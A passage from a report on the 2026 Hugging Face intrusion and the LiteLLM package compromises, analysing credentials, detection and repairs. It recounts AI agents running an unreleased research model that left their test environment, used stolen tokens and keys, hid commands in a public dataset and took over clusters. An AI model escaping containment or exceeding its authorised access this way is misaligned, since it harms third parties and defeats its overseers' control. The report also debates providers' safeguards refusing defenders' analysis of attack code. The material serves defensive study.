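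Dubach warns that readers may take the figure of five datasets as the full extent of the intrusion, but it covers only customer content. It leaves out four private code repositories and the credentials of production systems, which may be more useful to an attacker. Source code can help someone find further flaws long after the owner has replaced every credential.

### What the agents did not alter

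Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it checked its container images and published software packages and found them clean. Tampering with a popular model or one of Hugging Face's software libraries could have turned the break-in into a supply-chain attack on many thousands of users.

OpenAI's report shows that the agents came fairly close to altering the software. On 13 July they used a stolen key to change a private source repository and propose merging the change into the main code. The proposal automatically started a test job, which ran the agents' code and contacted an outside address. The proposal was later closed, and no altered code reached a release or the production systems. An approval rule like the one RAND recommends for weights protects the main code in this situation, but it doesn't stop the test job, which runs before anyone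 has reviewed the change.

OpenAI reports that agents "repurposed" a public dataset repository to store private data they had taken, which seems to conflict with Hugging Face's claim that public datasets were untouched. OpenAI does not say who owned the repository. Adding files to an obscure repository is very different from corrupting a dataset that people rely on, and Hugging Face's statement is best read as a claim about corruption.

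### Ordinary weaknesses or a critical shift

The two companies emphasised different things about the attack. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face described the agents' progress from the first worker as "a standard escalation shape". It saw the way the agents worked as new. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces the company's description of thousands of small automated decisions "executed at machine speed". In its first notice, the company also argued that such tools make a broad and patient campaign cheaper to run.

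OpenAI called the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". It said the intrusion was the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and that companies should stop assuming that a sophisticated operation needs people to direct it throughout. *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (Axios, 2026) describes it more cautiously as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

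Outside specialists mostly agree with Hugging Face about the techniques. *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*, by the internet-services company Akamai, divides the attack into seven steps, from using a permitted network path to hiding commands on public websites. Akamai says none of them would have surprised anyone in a security test in 2015. Willison called the attack "very sophisticated", which is compatible with Akamai's view because an attacker can combine old methods with great skill.

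OpenAI does not really dispute this. It writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that limited permissions, separated systems and strong authentication matter as much as ever. The companies disagree more about the target. OpenAI says the incident proved that agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments", but there are good reasons to doubt that description. The dataset workers held cluster credentials they did not need, and one credential gave access to several clusters. Researchers had also shown a similar route through another Hugging Face service two years earlier. The incident is strong evidence that agents can find and combine weaknesses like these, but much weaker evidence that they can defeat a well-defended company.

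The agents did more than routine work. The flaws in the dataset viewer were of a familiar type, but the agents had to discover them. They found the template flaw and two ways to misuse HDF5 files, and tried all three within a day.

The evidence that the agents worked at "machine speed" is mixed. On Saturday they averaged one recovered action every 11 seconds. Ordinary attack scripts are far faster, and a skilled human team might also get from one worker to several clusters in 13 hours. But a human team would struggle to keep up the agents' pace through a Saturday night while choosing each step, controlling dozens of workers and pursuing several routes at once. Nobody has had people attempt the same attack, so the size of the agents' advantage is unknown.

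Both companies have reasons to describe the attack as unprecedented. That description makes OpenAI's failure to contain its models look more forgivable, and OpenAI also sells the kind of AI that it urges defenders to adopt. Hugging Face's first notice stressed how different the attack was from anything it had handled before, and a company that has just lost data may prefer that explanation to one about its own settings.

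OpenAI also predicts that criminals will adopt groups of agents like these. The incident makes this plausible, but it involved an unreleased model at one of the richest AI companies, running without the usual restrictions. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its models attacked infrastructure outside the test over a hundred times less often when given the instructions it uses in its products. This is reassuring about models that stray from a legitimate task, but it offers little protection against a criminal whose model lacks such instructions.

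The disagreement mainly affects how long a company can safely leave a known weakness unrepaired. Replicate, for example, had put off encrypting its internal traffic. If attackers can easily spend a whole weekend testing every setting, such delays become more dangerous, even when the weakness is ordinary. OpenAI recommends several independent defences for each thing a company wants to protect, because an attacker may find the single mistake in an otherwise perfect system.

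### Repairs to the viewer and the clusters

Hugging Face said in its first notice that it had closed the routes through which the datasets ran code. It also rebuilt the affected nodes and tightened its admission controls, the rules Kubernetes applies before starting a container. These rules can reject any container that requests access to its host's files or processes, as the agents' containers did.

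Some of the repairs are visible in the dataset viewer's public code. *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face*, by the security company Hacktron, describes a change that limits the viewer to the five types of storage it needs. Uploaders can no longer use the feature with the unsafe template. Before the repair, the viewer connected to whatever storage an uploader named and only then checked whether the file belonged to the uploader's dataset, which was too late to prevent harm. Hugging Face also added automated tests to catch the flaw if a later change brings it back.

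An approved list of this sort avoids the main weakness of blocklists, but it only controls where the viewer may fetch a file from, and an HDF5 file can point to other files after the viewer has opened it. A platform also has to make its reader refuse such references, or run the reader on a machine with no private files. The separate machine is safer because it also protects against any other format that turns out to have a similar feature.

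Other changes limited what an intruder on a worker could do. Kubernetes normally gives each container a token for contacting the cluster's control software, even if it doesn't need one. Hugging Face stopped giving these tokens to the dataset workers automatically. An agent had used a worker's token to read the access tool's credential, so this change, if made earlier, might have stopped the attack from spreading to other clusters even with the template flaw unfixed. Hugging Face also prevented programs in the workers from gaining extra privileges, removed special operating-system permissions and filtered the workers' requests to the kernel. These measures make it harder to get from a container to the node, but they cannot rule out an escape through an unknown kernel flaw.

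These repairs cover one service. Any other part of a hub that automatically opens strangers' uploads, such as a scanner or format converter, needs the same examination.

### Blocked networks with shared services

OpenAI also concluded from the incident that denying its test workloads direct internet access was not enough when they could reach shared services, cloud systems or private links that had connections of their own. To find such routes, an administrator has to trace the onward connections of each service the machine can contact, all the way to the edge of the network.

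OpenAI now bars its high-risk workloads from any direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web pages for particular jobs. It puts network controls around each sandbox and around the whole cluster, so an intruder would have to defeat both. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that the workloads share, and preventing a compromised service from changing the rules that confine it. These restrictions are inconvenient because researchers and their models often need software packages and documents from outside.

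The agents sent commands to the 41 Hugging Face dataset workers through a public dataset on the hub. The control program on each worker regularly collected the commands from the dataset and uploaded the results there. A firewall that blocked the workers from the rest of the internet would not have stopped this, because the workers have to contact the hub to do their job.

A worker only needs to read the dataset it is processing and return rows to the viewer, so the platform can narrow the connection by refusing the worker's requests for any other dataset and rejecting all uploads from it. These limits would have to apply to the worker whatever token it presents, because an intruder can bring a token from elsewhere.

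## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: credentials, detection and repair

OpenAI's agents used software flaws to get into Hugging Face, then advanced mostly with credentials. They had found some of these on the public internet before the break-in and took the rest from Hugging Face's machines.

### Tokens already in public view

Agents at OpenAI had been using other people's Hugging Face tokens since May 2026. On 13 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run used an already public token to search the hub for a missing file it needed. On 26 May other agents found six exposed tokens. They used these to create a repository, then ran a small program that relayed web traffic through Spaces, Hugging Face's application-hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence linking this episode to the July intrusion. On 10 July an agent found 14 tokens in a public dataset on the hub, confirmed that the accounts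 behind them could write to the platform, and posted them where other agents could read them.

A write token for an ordinary account gives no access to Hugging Face's internal systems, but it does let its holder upload a dataset. The agents got in the next day through such an upload, probably from one of the 14 accounts. Anyone can open a free account, so the tokens may only have saved the agents the trouble of doing so. The consequences were worse for the tokens' owners, because the agents could now act in their names.

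The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the remaining two.

Leaked keys are common enough that a persistent searcher can expect to find some. The GitGuardian report that found most leaked credentials from 2022 still working also counted about 1.3 million leaked keys for AI services in public GitHub code in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. In November 2025 Wiz reported that 65% of the companies it had examined from a Forbes list of 50 leading AI firms had leaked working credentials on GitHub. One had exposed a Hugging Face token that gave access to about a thousand private models. Both companies sell tools that find such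 leaks, and part of the growth comes from more people using AI services. Even so, the 14 tokens that the agents found, tested and shared within a day are a tiny number beside these totals.

On 31 May 2024, Hugging Face announced that someone had gained unauthorised access to Spaces and might have read some of the secrets that customers stored there. It cancelled the Hugging Face tokens among them, moved the secrets to a dedicated key-management service and recommended fine-grained tokens. It also said it had become better at finding and cancelling leaked tokens, and that it planned to retire the ordinary read and write tokens. Two years later, its documentation still described those ordinary tokens, and at least 14 working tokens were in a public dataset on its own site. Hugging Face tokens follow a fixed pattern, so scanning public datasets for that pattern is one of the easier improvements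 the company could make.

### From the worker's settings to 136 keys

The private settings, called environment variables, that a dataset worker disclosed on Saturday 11 July included a fixed password for the dataset service's internal database. Delinea, which sells identity-security software, notes in *Every credential was a read* that environment variables are one of the oldest places to keep a credential. They have no access control of their own, no log of who read them and no expiry date. The agents logged in to the database six minutes after taking control of a node. Hugging Face checked the database's log for the whole intrusion and found no changes, and it found no bulk copying in its network records.

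By then the agents could also read the secrets that Kubernetes stored for other programs. According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), they opened a single production secret containing 136 keys at 20:23 UTC. Encryption did not protect the stored secrets. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI and reviewed by a person, Kubernetes decrypts a secret for any account with permission to read it, and the agents held such an account.

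Storing 136 keys in one object is convenient for whoever maintains the programs that need them, but it also lets a program that needs only one key read the other 135.

| Credential | Where the agents got it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 user tokens | A public dataset | Uploads under the users' names |
| Database password | The worker's settings | Read access to the dataset service's internal database |
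| Temporary cloud credentials | The metadata service | The cluster's control software, with the rights of the node |
| Network key | The secret with 136 keys | Hugging Face's private network |
| Access tool's credential | A cluster secret | Administrator rights on two clusters |
| Signing key | A cluster secret | Identity tokens that the agents wrote themselves |

Several clusters shared the access tool's credential, so it worked on all of them. trackr.live cites Hugging Face's statement that the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second. The shared credential explains this better than the speed of AI attackers does, although the event has become a popular example of that speed. A person with the same credential would have reached both clusters almost as easily.

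The signing key may have been the most valuable credential the agents stole. Many of a company's services trust an identity token if it was signed with the company's private key. With that key, the agents could write tokens for any identity they chose, and the services they attacked accepted them. One forged token let an agent download the 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. Issuing a token normally leaves a record, but forging one doesn't create that record because the forger never contacts the issuing service. A stolen signing key also keeps working until every service stops trusting it.

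Similarly, in July agents inside OpenAI stole the signing key of the company's package proxy and left it in storage that anyone on the research network could read. On 19 July agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found the key and made themselves administrators of the proxy again.

trackr.live recommends keeping a signing key in a dedicated device or cloud service that signs messages and never releases the key. This prevents theft of the key, but an intruder who controls the program that requests signatures can still request forged tokens. The service therefore also needs a check in front of it that refuses unusual identities, recipients and lifetimes.

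### One network key and 181 machines

One of the 136 keys was for Tailscale, whose software links a customer's computers into a private network wherever they are. A new computer joins by presenting an authentication key. Hugging Face used this key for automated test machines, which start and stop all day, so it was reusable. Global Nerdy's *Would hardened Tailscale have changed the Hugging Face outcome?* (2026) adds that the key never expired.

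According to Intelliway's timeline, the agents first used the key at 21:23 on Saturday, to enrol a machine they had compromised. They then copied it to temporary computers outside Hugging Face and, over several days, made 181 enrolments in total. Each had a random name and a new address, so the number of separate computers may be smaller. Every enrolled machine received the same access as a real test machine, according to Tailscale's post as quoted on the blog skybrian-links. Being on the network helped the agents get past the restrictions around Hugging Face's source code, which they copied on Monday.

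Tailscale's software behaved as designed. The company says that nobody found or exploited a flaw in its product, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Global Nerdy is better evidence because its author works for NetFoundry, which sells a competing product. It describes a valid key that anyone holding it could reuse. OpenAI's account of the network access also refers only to stolen credentials.

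NetFoundry and Tailscale disagree about how much blame the design deserves. NetFoundry's *Hugging Face Breach* contrasts a reusable key with enrolment that works once and only for a machine whose identity the network has verified. It also says that the agents went undetected for four and a half days, but that was the length of the whole campaign, and they spent less time inside Hugging Face. Tailscale concedes that it should have been able to prevent the misuse.

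### Three ways to avoid storing long-lived keys

Tailscale's post discusses three replacements for keys like the ones the agents stole, and the company sells products for two of them. Readers can check its claims against the details of the intrusion.

With short-lived credentials, a program called a vault stores the long-lived key and gives out only temporary ones. If the network key had been valid for 15 minutes, it would have expired before the agents used it, because they read it at 20:23 and first used it an hour later. They might have acted faster if they had needed to, but they could not have kept enrolling outside machines for days with one copied key.

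Short credential lifetimes do much less against an intruder who can request new credentials. At Hugging Face, the agents asked the cluster's control software for other services' tokens and received ones valid for 24 hours. A token can name the only service that should accept it, which prevents its reuse elsewhere, but trackr.live points out that whoever requests the token can usually choose that service. Vaults are also laborious to set up and maintain, as Tailscale admits.

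Workload identity lets a program join the network without storing a key. The cloud provider gives each job it starts a signed statement of its identity that expires quickly. The network checks the signature and admits the job. Plushcap's *Better authentication with workload identity federation*, a summary of Tailscale's announcement, lists Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and GitHub's automated jobs among the supported systems.

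Tailscale argues that this arrangement would have made the reusable key unnecessary. The argument is convincing for that key, and a compromised dataset worker could not have proved that it was a test job. The other 135 keys would still have existed.

However, an intruder who runs code inside a workload acquires its identity. The agents misused this kind of identity when they obtained the node's temporary credentials from the metadata service and logged in to the cluster as the node. On 13 July they also got one of Hugging Face's test jobs to run their code, and such a job might have been able to join the network. They needed other access to reach that point, so workload identity would at least have added steps to the attack.

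A credential proxy is a separate, well-protected server that adds the credential to a program's request before forwarding it. The program never sees the credential, so an intruder can't copy it from the program. Tailscale, which sells a credential proxy called Border0, claims that if Hugging Face had fully deployed it, the agents could not have read the 136 keys and the proxy would have logged every attempt to use one.

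The claim depends heavily on the proxy being "fully deployed". A proxy protects only the credentials that people have moved into it, and Hugging Face would have had to route every service behind those keys through it. An intruder on a worker could also have sent requests through the proxy for as long as the proxy trusted that worker. The shop in the first section had this weakness, because the intruder could use the application's token without possessing it. A proxy still helps because the intruder has to stay on the compromised machine, where the defender can cut off access in one place. However, the proxy becomes the most attractive target on the network. Tailscale says its product is new and most of its customers have not looked at it yet.

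None of the three replacements determines how much access a credential should give. SANS Internet Storm Center, which sells no such product, recommends combining short-lived credentials with least privilege, which means granting a program only the access it needs. Hugging Face has since withdrawn the dataset workers' automatic cluster tokens and blocked all its containers from the metadata service, according to trackr.live. The metadata block is much like a step Wiz recommended in 2024.

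### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face's monitoring software collects records from many systems, most of them harmless, and uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for combinations that suggest an attack. In its first notice, Hugging Face said that this correlation had revealed the compromise. But according to its later timeline, the software had connected the events without ranking the result as critical, so it never called the staff on duty.

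This happened over a weekend. A phone call on Saturday evening might have prevented Monday's copying of the source code.

AuthMind, a security company, offers a possible explanation for the low ranking, which is that programs constantly read their own tokens, request new ones and join the network, so a system that scores each event separately would rate them as normal. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the early probes were each too weak to require escalation. trackr.live suggests ranking the sequence instead. A worker that lists its own permissions, then requests another program's token, starts a privileged container and reads secrets is behaving very differently from one that does only one of these things.

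Hugging Face says that a serious alert now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. If the model ranks the next attack as routine, no one will be paged, so the ranking has to improve too. Hugging Face says it has also improved its detection. Ranking too many alerts as critical would create another problem, because staff who are woken every night for nothing will eventually stop responding.

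Decoys avoid some of this difficulty. SANS recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because automated attackers cannot easily distinguish them from real ones. If one of the 136 keys had been a fake that triggered an alarm, any use of it would have been strong evidence of an intrusion, since no legitimate program would need it. The SANS article takes this recommendation from a paper its author co-wrote, and gives no measurements of how well decoys work against agents.

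OpenAI also missed warnings. On 27 June its monitoring detected scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, but those on duty advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator rights over the package proxy. They took that proxy offline, revoked credentials and stopped giving new jobs a shared one. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents began to escape through another flaw in the proxy software. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. Software at both companies detected signs of trouble, but the companies misjudged how urgent they were.

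### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew where the attack had come from.

Two days later an unusual pattern of requests on OpenAI's research network set off an alert. Investigators traced the activity to an account on an outside storage service where agents had been keeping files, and found Hugging Face credentials in those files. On 20 July OpenAI warned Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package proxy and the same storage account.

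The replaced credentials thus served as evidence, because the same stolen key is unlikely to turn up in two investigations by coincidence. Shared tools and methods are weaker evidence, since many attackers use the same ones. OpenAI ended the active ExploitGym tests and blocked new ones.

### Replacing keys, rebuilding machines and locking up the model

Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew the agents had taken, began replacing others as a precaution, and asked all its users to replace their access tokens. Replacing a signing key takes longer to have effect, because services that check tokens usually keep a copy of the matching public key, and some refresh it only every few hours. A forged token can keep working until it expires or the service drops the old key, so trackr.live advises companies to find out how long each of their services keeps its copy.

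The company also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to SANS. The agents had scattered pieces of benchmark code across its machines, and responders could not tell these from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding was faster than examining every piece would have been.

OpenAI had a different asset to secure, the weights of the research model that carried out most of the intrusion. The model had shown what it could do without safeguards, and anyone who stole the weights could run it without them. On 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over a cluster in OpenAI's research infrastructure, which made the risk of theft harder to dismiss.

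By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family and locked down the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and those derived from it. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which few people had been using and which had been missed even though the whole company was looking. RAND described this difficulty with scattered copies.

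### When commercial models refuse the evidence

Hugging Face retrieved the agents' logs while it was ending the intrusion, but much of their content was encrypted and split into pieces. Responders had to decode the commands, match them with the company's own records and work out which of more than 17,000 events had done any harm. Some of the evidence was misleading because the logs mixed real actions with benchmark code and the agents' own commentary.

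Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models through their online interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code. The company then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, the model helped decipher most of the encrypted commands. Hugging Face says it completed in hours what would normally take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the working credentials in it, inside the company.

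The refusals drew sharp criticism. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, similarly told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a team in the middle of an incident cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security". Delangue's business depends on open models and Sacks generally objects to limits on American models, but the refusals did happen, and other responders will submit the same kind of material.

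Providers have good reasons to refuse. A provider sees only the text of a request, and a responder asking what attack code does looks much like a criminal asking why it doesn't work. Anyone can claim to be the victim, so a provider that accepted the claim without checking would in effect have no safeguard, and its model could help repair a broken exploit as readily as explain one. Governments also press providers to restrict such help. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the US administration blocked distribution of two Anthropic models after learning that users could bypass one model's restrictions on cyber-attacks. It also initially asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about that model's restrictions.

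The intrusion is evidence for safeguards, because the models responsible were running without the usual ones. OpenAI argues in its report that the monitoring it applies to its commercial products would have identified the attack as unsafe. Hugging Face was frustrated, but wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Critics reply that attackers can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. This weakens the case for refusals but doesn't remove it. Forlini cites reports that GLM-5.2 roughly matches GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, so refusals that work still keep criminals from using the strongest hosted models. They also block honest responders who haven't arranged access in advance.

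A provider can reduce this burden on defenders by checking who its customers are and giving approved defenders fewer restrictions. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into such a programme after the incident, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Confirms 'Significant Security Incident'*. In the same article, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf says that defenders under attack need access to such tools within hours or even minutes. Approval may take longer than that if they apply during an attack. Approval also does not solve the confidentiality problem, because responders would still be sending their logs, and any working credentials in them, to an outside company.

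Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model that can run on their own machines. SANS agrees, and the Internet Storm Center adds that the test should use real malicious files, since a model may answer general security questions but refuse to work with such files. Running a model locally is easier for Hugging Face than for most companies, since a small company is unlikely to keep enough idle hardware for a model as large as GLM-5.2. A small company could instead apply for approved access now and remove the credentials from its logs before sending them.

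## The LiteLLM package compromise of 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets developers write requests in one format and translates them for many model providers. Developers can install it as a package in a Python application or run it as a gateway like the one in the first section. Either way, the provider keys are usually on the same machine, and the gateway can also store them in its own database. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month.

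In March 2026, criminals published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the computers that ran them. The maintainers then rebuilt their release process, and in October an attacker used the new process to publish a third malicious version.

### How a security scanner gave away the right to publish

Python developers share packages on the Python Package Index (PyPI), and installer programs download them from there. Only a package's maintainers may publish new versions, which they can do with a token. Large projects usually publish through a build system, a series of automated jobs that test the code, scan it for flaws and upload the package. An attacker who controls one of those jobs may be able to read the token.

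LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, a popular open-source tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) traces the compromise to 19 March, when the criminal group TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a tampered version of Trivy. The build system installed it automatically, and the attackers used it to steal LiteLLM's PyPI tokens.

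In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, name three weaknesses in the build system. It did not fix the version of Trivy it installed, all of its jobs shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing the package and its container images. A scanner does not need a publishing token, and Trivy could not have read this one if the scan had run in a separate environment.

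With the token, the attackers could upload to PyPI without changing the project's source code, so anyone who inspected the public source would have found nothing wrong. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware, notes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that GitHub had no release matching the version on PyPI.

### What the March versions collected

Version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the gateway part of the package. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that Python runs every time it starts, regardless of the program.

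FutureSearch says that installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the code, but the official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), says the code ran when a program imported part of the package. The startup file supports FutureSearch's account, so owners should treat any machine that installed 1.82.8 as exposed.

The code searched for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It also requested temporary credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's. On a machine with a Kubernetes account, it tried to read all the cluster's secrets and start a privileged container on every node. According to OSV, it also installed a program that contacted another server for further instructions, so deleting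 the package did not necessarily end the intruder's access.

A mistake by the attackers exposed the malware. Each time it ran, it started another copy of Python, which ran the startup file again, until the computer crashed. A FutureSearch engineer traced a frozen laptop to the malware with the help of an AI coding assistant. Hundreds of automated accounts then flooded the public discussion of the problem on GitHub in an attempt to drown out the warning.

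### Installing a package that nobody chose

At 10:58, six minutes after the upload, the code editor on the FutureSearch engineer's laptop started a plugin that depended on LiteLLM, although the engineer had not asked for LiteLLM (FutureSearch, 2026).

Most packages need other packages to work, and each lists the ones it needs and the versions it accepts. The installer fetches those packages, then the packages they need, which programmers call transitive dependencies. Authors often set only a minimum version, and the installer normally picks the newest version allowed. A new release can therefore reach thousands of computers without their owners deciding to install it.

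FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. Most of these had set a minimum version and no maximum, and 383 had set a maximum too high to exclude the malicious versions. SOCRadar (2026), a security company, lists widely used AI tools such as DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI among the indirect routes by which those versions could reach users. FutureSearch did not count packages two or more steps away from LiteLLM, so the full number is larger. But a package that allowed the malicious versions caused harm only if someone did a fresh install while they were available.

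### Downloads, stolen files and victims

Sources disagree about how long the two compromised versions were available on PyPI. The maintainers say about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch says 46, with PyPI blocking both versions at 11:25. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. That download count fits PyPI's longer period better, because over 46 minutes it would average about 2,600 a minute, well above the 1,700 or so that PyPI estimates as normal for all versions of LiteLLM together. The safest period for a company to search is the one in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which runs until 16:00 UTC, by which time the maintainers and PyPI had deleted both versions.

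None of these figures measures the number of victims. An automated job may download the same package dozens of times a day, often onto a temporary machine with little worth stealing, while one download into a company's internal store may supply many machines. FutureSearch inferred from the way the startup file works that 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 by one installer meant 23,142 infected environments. The early estimates of several hundred thousand affected systems were weaker still. Heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* (2026) describes them as projections from LiteLLM's usual download rate.

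Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed about a week later that the compromise had affected it. Fortune (2026) reported that the breach may have exposed company and user data, and that claims about the loss of customers' datasets were unconfirmed. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called Mercor the first organisation to acknowledge harm from TeamPCP's campaign. An extortion group claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes from the company, but such groups have reason to exaggerate.

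In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. CloudSEK separately counted a similar number of organisations, but stressed that these were exposures, not confirmed breaches. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed with several of the organisations that the archive is real, but LiteLLM was probably not the source of most of it. SOCRadar found that 95% of the affected organisations appeared in the data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed, which leaves roughly 125 of about 2,500 that first appeared afterwards. The others probably lost their secrets through Trivy, which many companies' build systems ran.

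| Figure | What it counts | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 46,996 | Downloads of the two malicious versions in 46 minutes | FutureSearch |
| More than 119,000 | Downloads before the quarantine, on PyPI's longer timeline | PyPI |
| 433,909 | Files in the stolen archive | Hudson Rock |
| 2,488 | Corporate domains linked to those files | Hudson Rock |
| 78,330 | Secrets taken from 2,186 organisations between 19 and 24 March | StepSecurity, cited by Corgea (2026) |

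Press coverage often merged these figures. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* refers to 434,000 exposed build pipelines, but Hudson Rock's figure is for files, and one pipeline can leave many files. Some files contain passwords and keys with nothing to identify their owner, so some companies may never receive a warning.

### A second malicious release, through the official process

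After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a private repository and began signing its container images. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. The project also adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that lets a maintainer register the project's release job in advance. PyPI then gives that job a short-lived token for each release, much as Hugging Face does for build jobs.

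*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes how an attacker got past LiteLLM's defences on 21 October. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM had accidentally published the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. Staff noticed, removed the key from view and listed it for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the system, which held a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it gave full control of every repository.

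The attacker then ran jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories to extract more credentials, including two engineers' tokens. After failing to get a change to the release process approved in the normal way, they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pointed the release job at a copy of LiteLLM under an account whose name differed from the real one by one hyphen.

The rule about the office laptop might have stopped the release, but that week LiteLLM had relaxed it to send out fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. RAND's two-person rule for model weights works only if two people are involved, and LiteLLM's system could check only for two accounts. The delay that RAND adds at SL4 would have been more useful, since the release went out at about 4:40 a.m. in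 California and staff noticed it shortly before 6. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the laptop rule anyway.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) gives an earlier explanation, that the tokens came from logs on an exposed server. Jensen and Wang say their account replaces those first updates.

The malicious version, 1.107.0, was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. The malware again used Python startup files, and it also searched the gateway's database for provider keys. About four and a half hours after the theft, Wiz saw the attacker testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials could access. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense.

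### Locked versions and waiting periods

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package an application uses, including indirect dependencies, and the installer refuses anything else. In March, this protected anyone whose lock file predated the attack and who did not update it that day. LiteLLM's official container image was also unaffected because it used fixed versions. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version available.

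A lock file protects only the application it belongs to. If the author of a library locks their own copy of LiteLLM but publishes the library with a loose requirement, their users can still receive a malicious version. Container images also need to be locked to a specific version. In October the "latest" label pointed to a malicious image for more than two hours, so a company that always fetched that label was exposed without ever asking for version 1.107.0.

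Lock files eventually need updating, and a waiting period helps when they do. PyPI recommends setting the installer to ignore packages published within, for example, the past three days. That would have blocked all three malicious LiteLLM versions, each of which was available for less than three hours. A waiting period also delays urgent fixes, so PyPI advises companies to combine it with a tool that finds known flaws and lets security updates through.

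Security companies can discover malware even if everyone else waits to install new releases, because they examine new packages whether or not their customers install them. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several of these companies spotted the malicious October release within six minutes. The March discovery, however, depended on a machine that had installed the package within minutes, which supports the objection that nobody would discover malware if everyone waited. The October release stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half after it was spotted, which is a good reason for everyone else to wait.

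### Publishing rights and secrets in the build system

FutureSearch argued in March that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the attack, because the attackers would have had to take over the project's release job, not just steal a token. That was probably true of the March attack. In October, however, the attacker did take over the release job, and LiteLLM (2026) concedes that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature was genuine, so checking it would not have helped.

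The build records were more useful than the signature. According to an analysis by the security company Socket, cited by Help Net Security, the container image's records named the lookalike repository as its source. A user's software could have compared that name with the real one and rejected the image automatically, whereas few people would notice a hyphen by eye.

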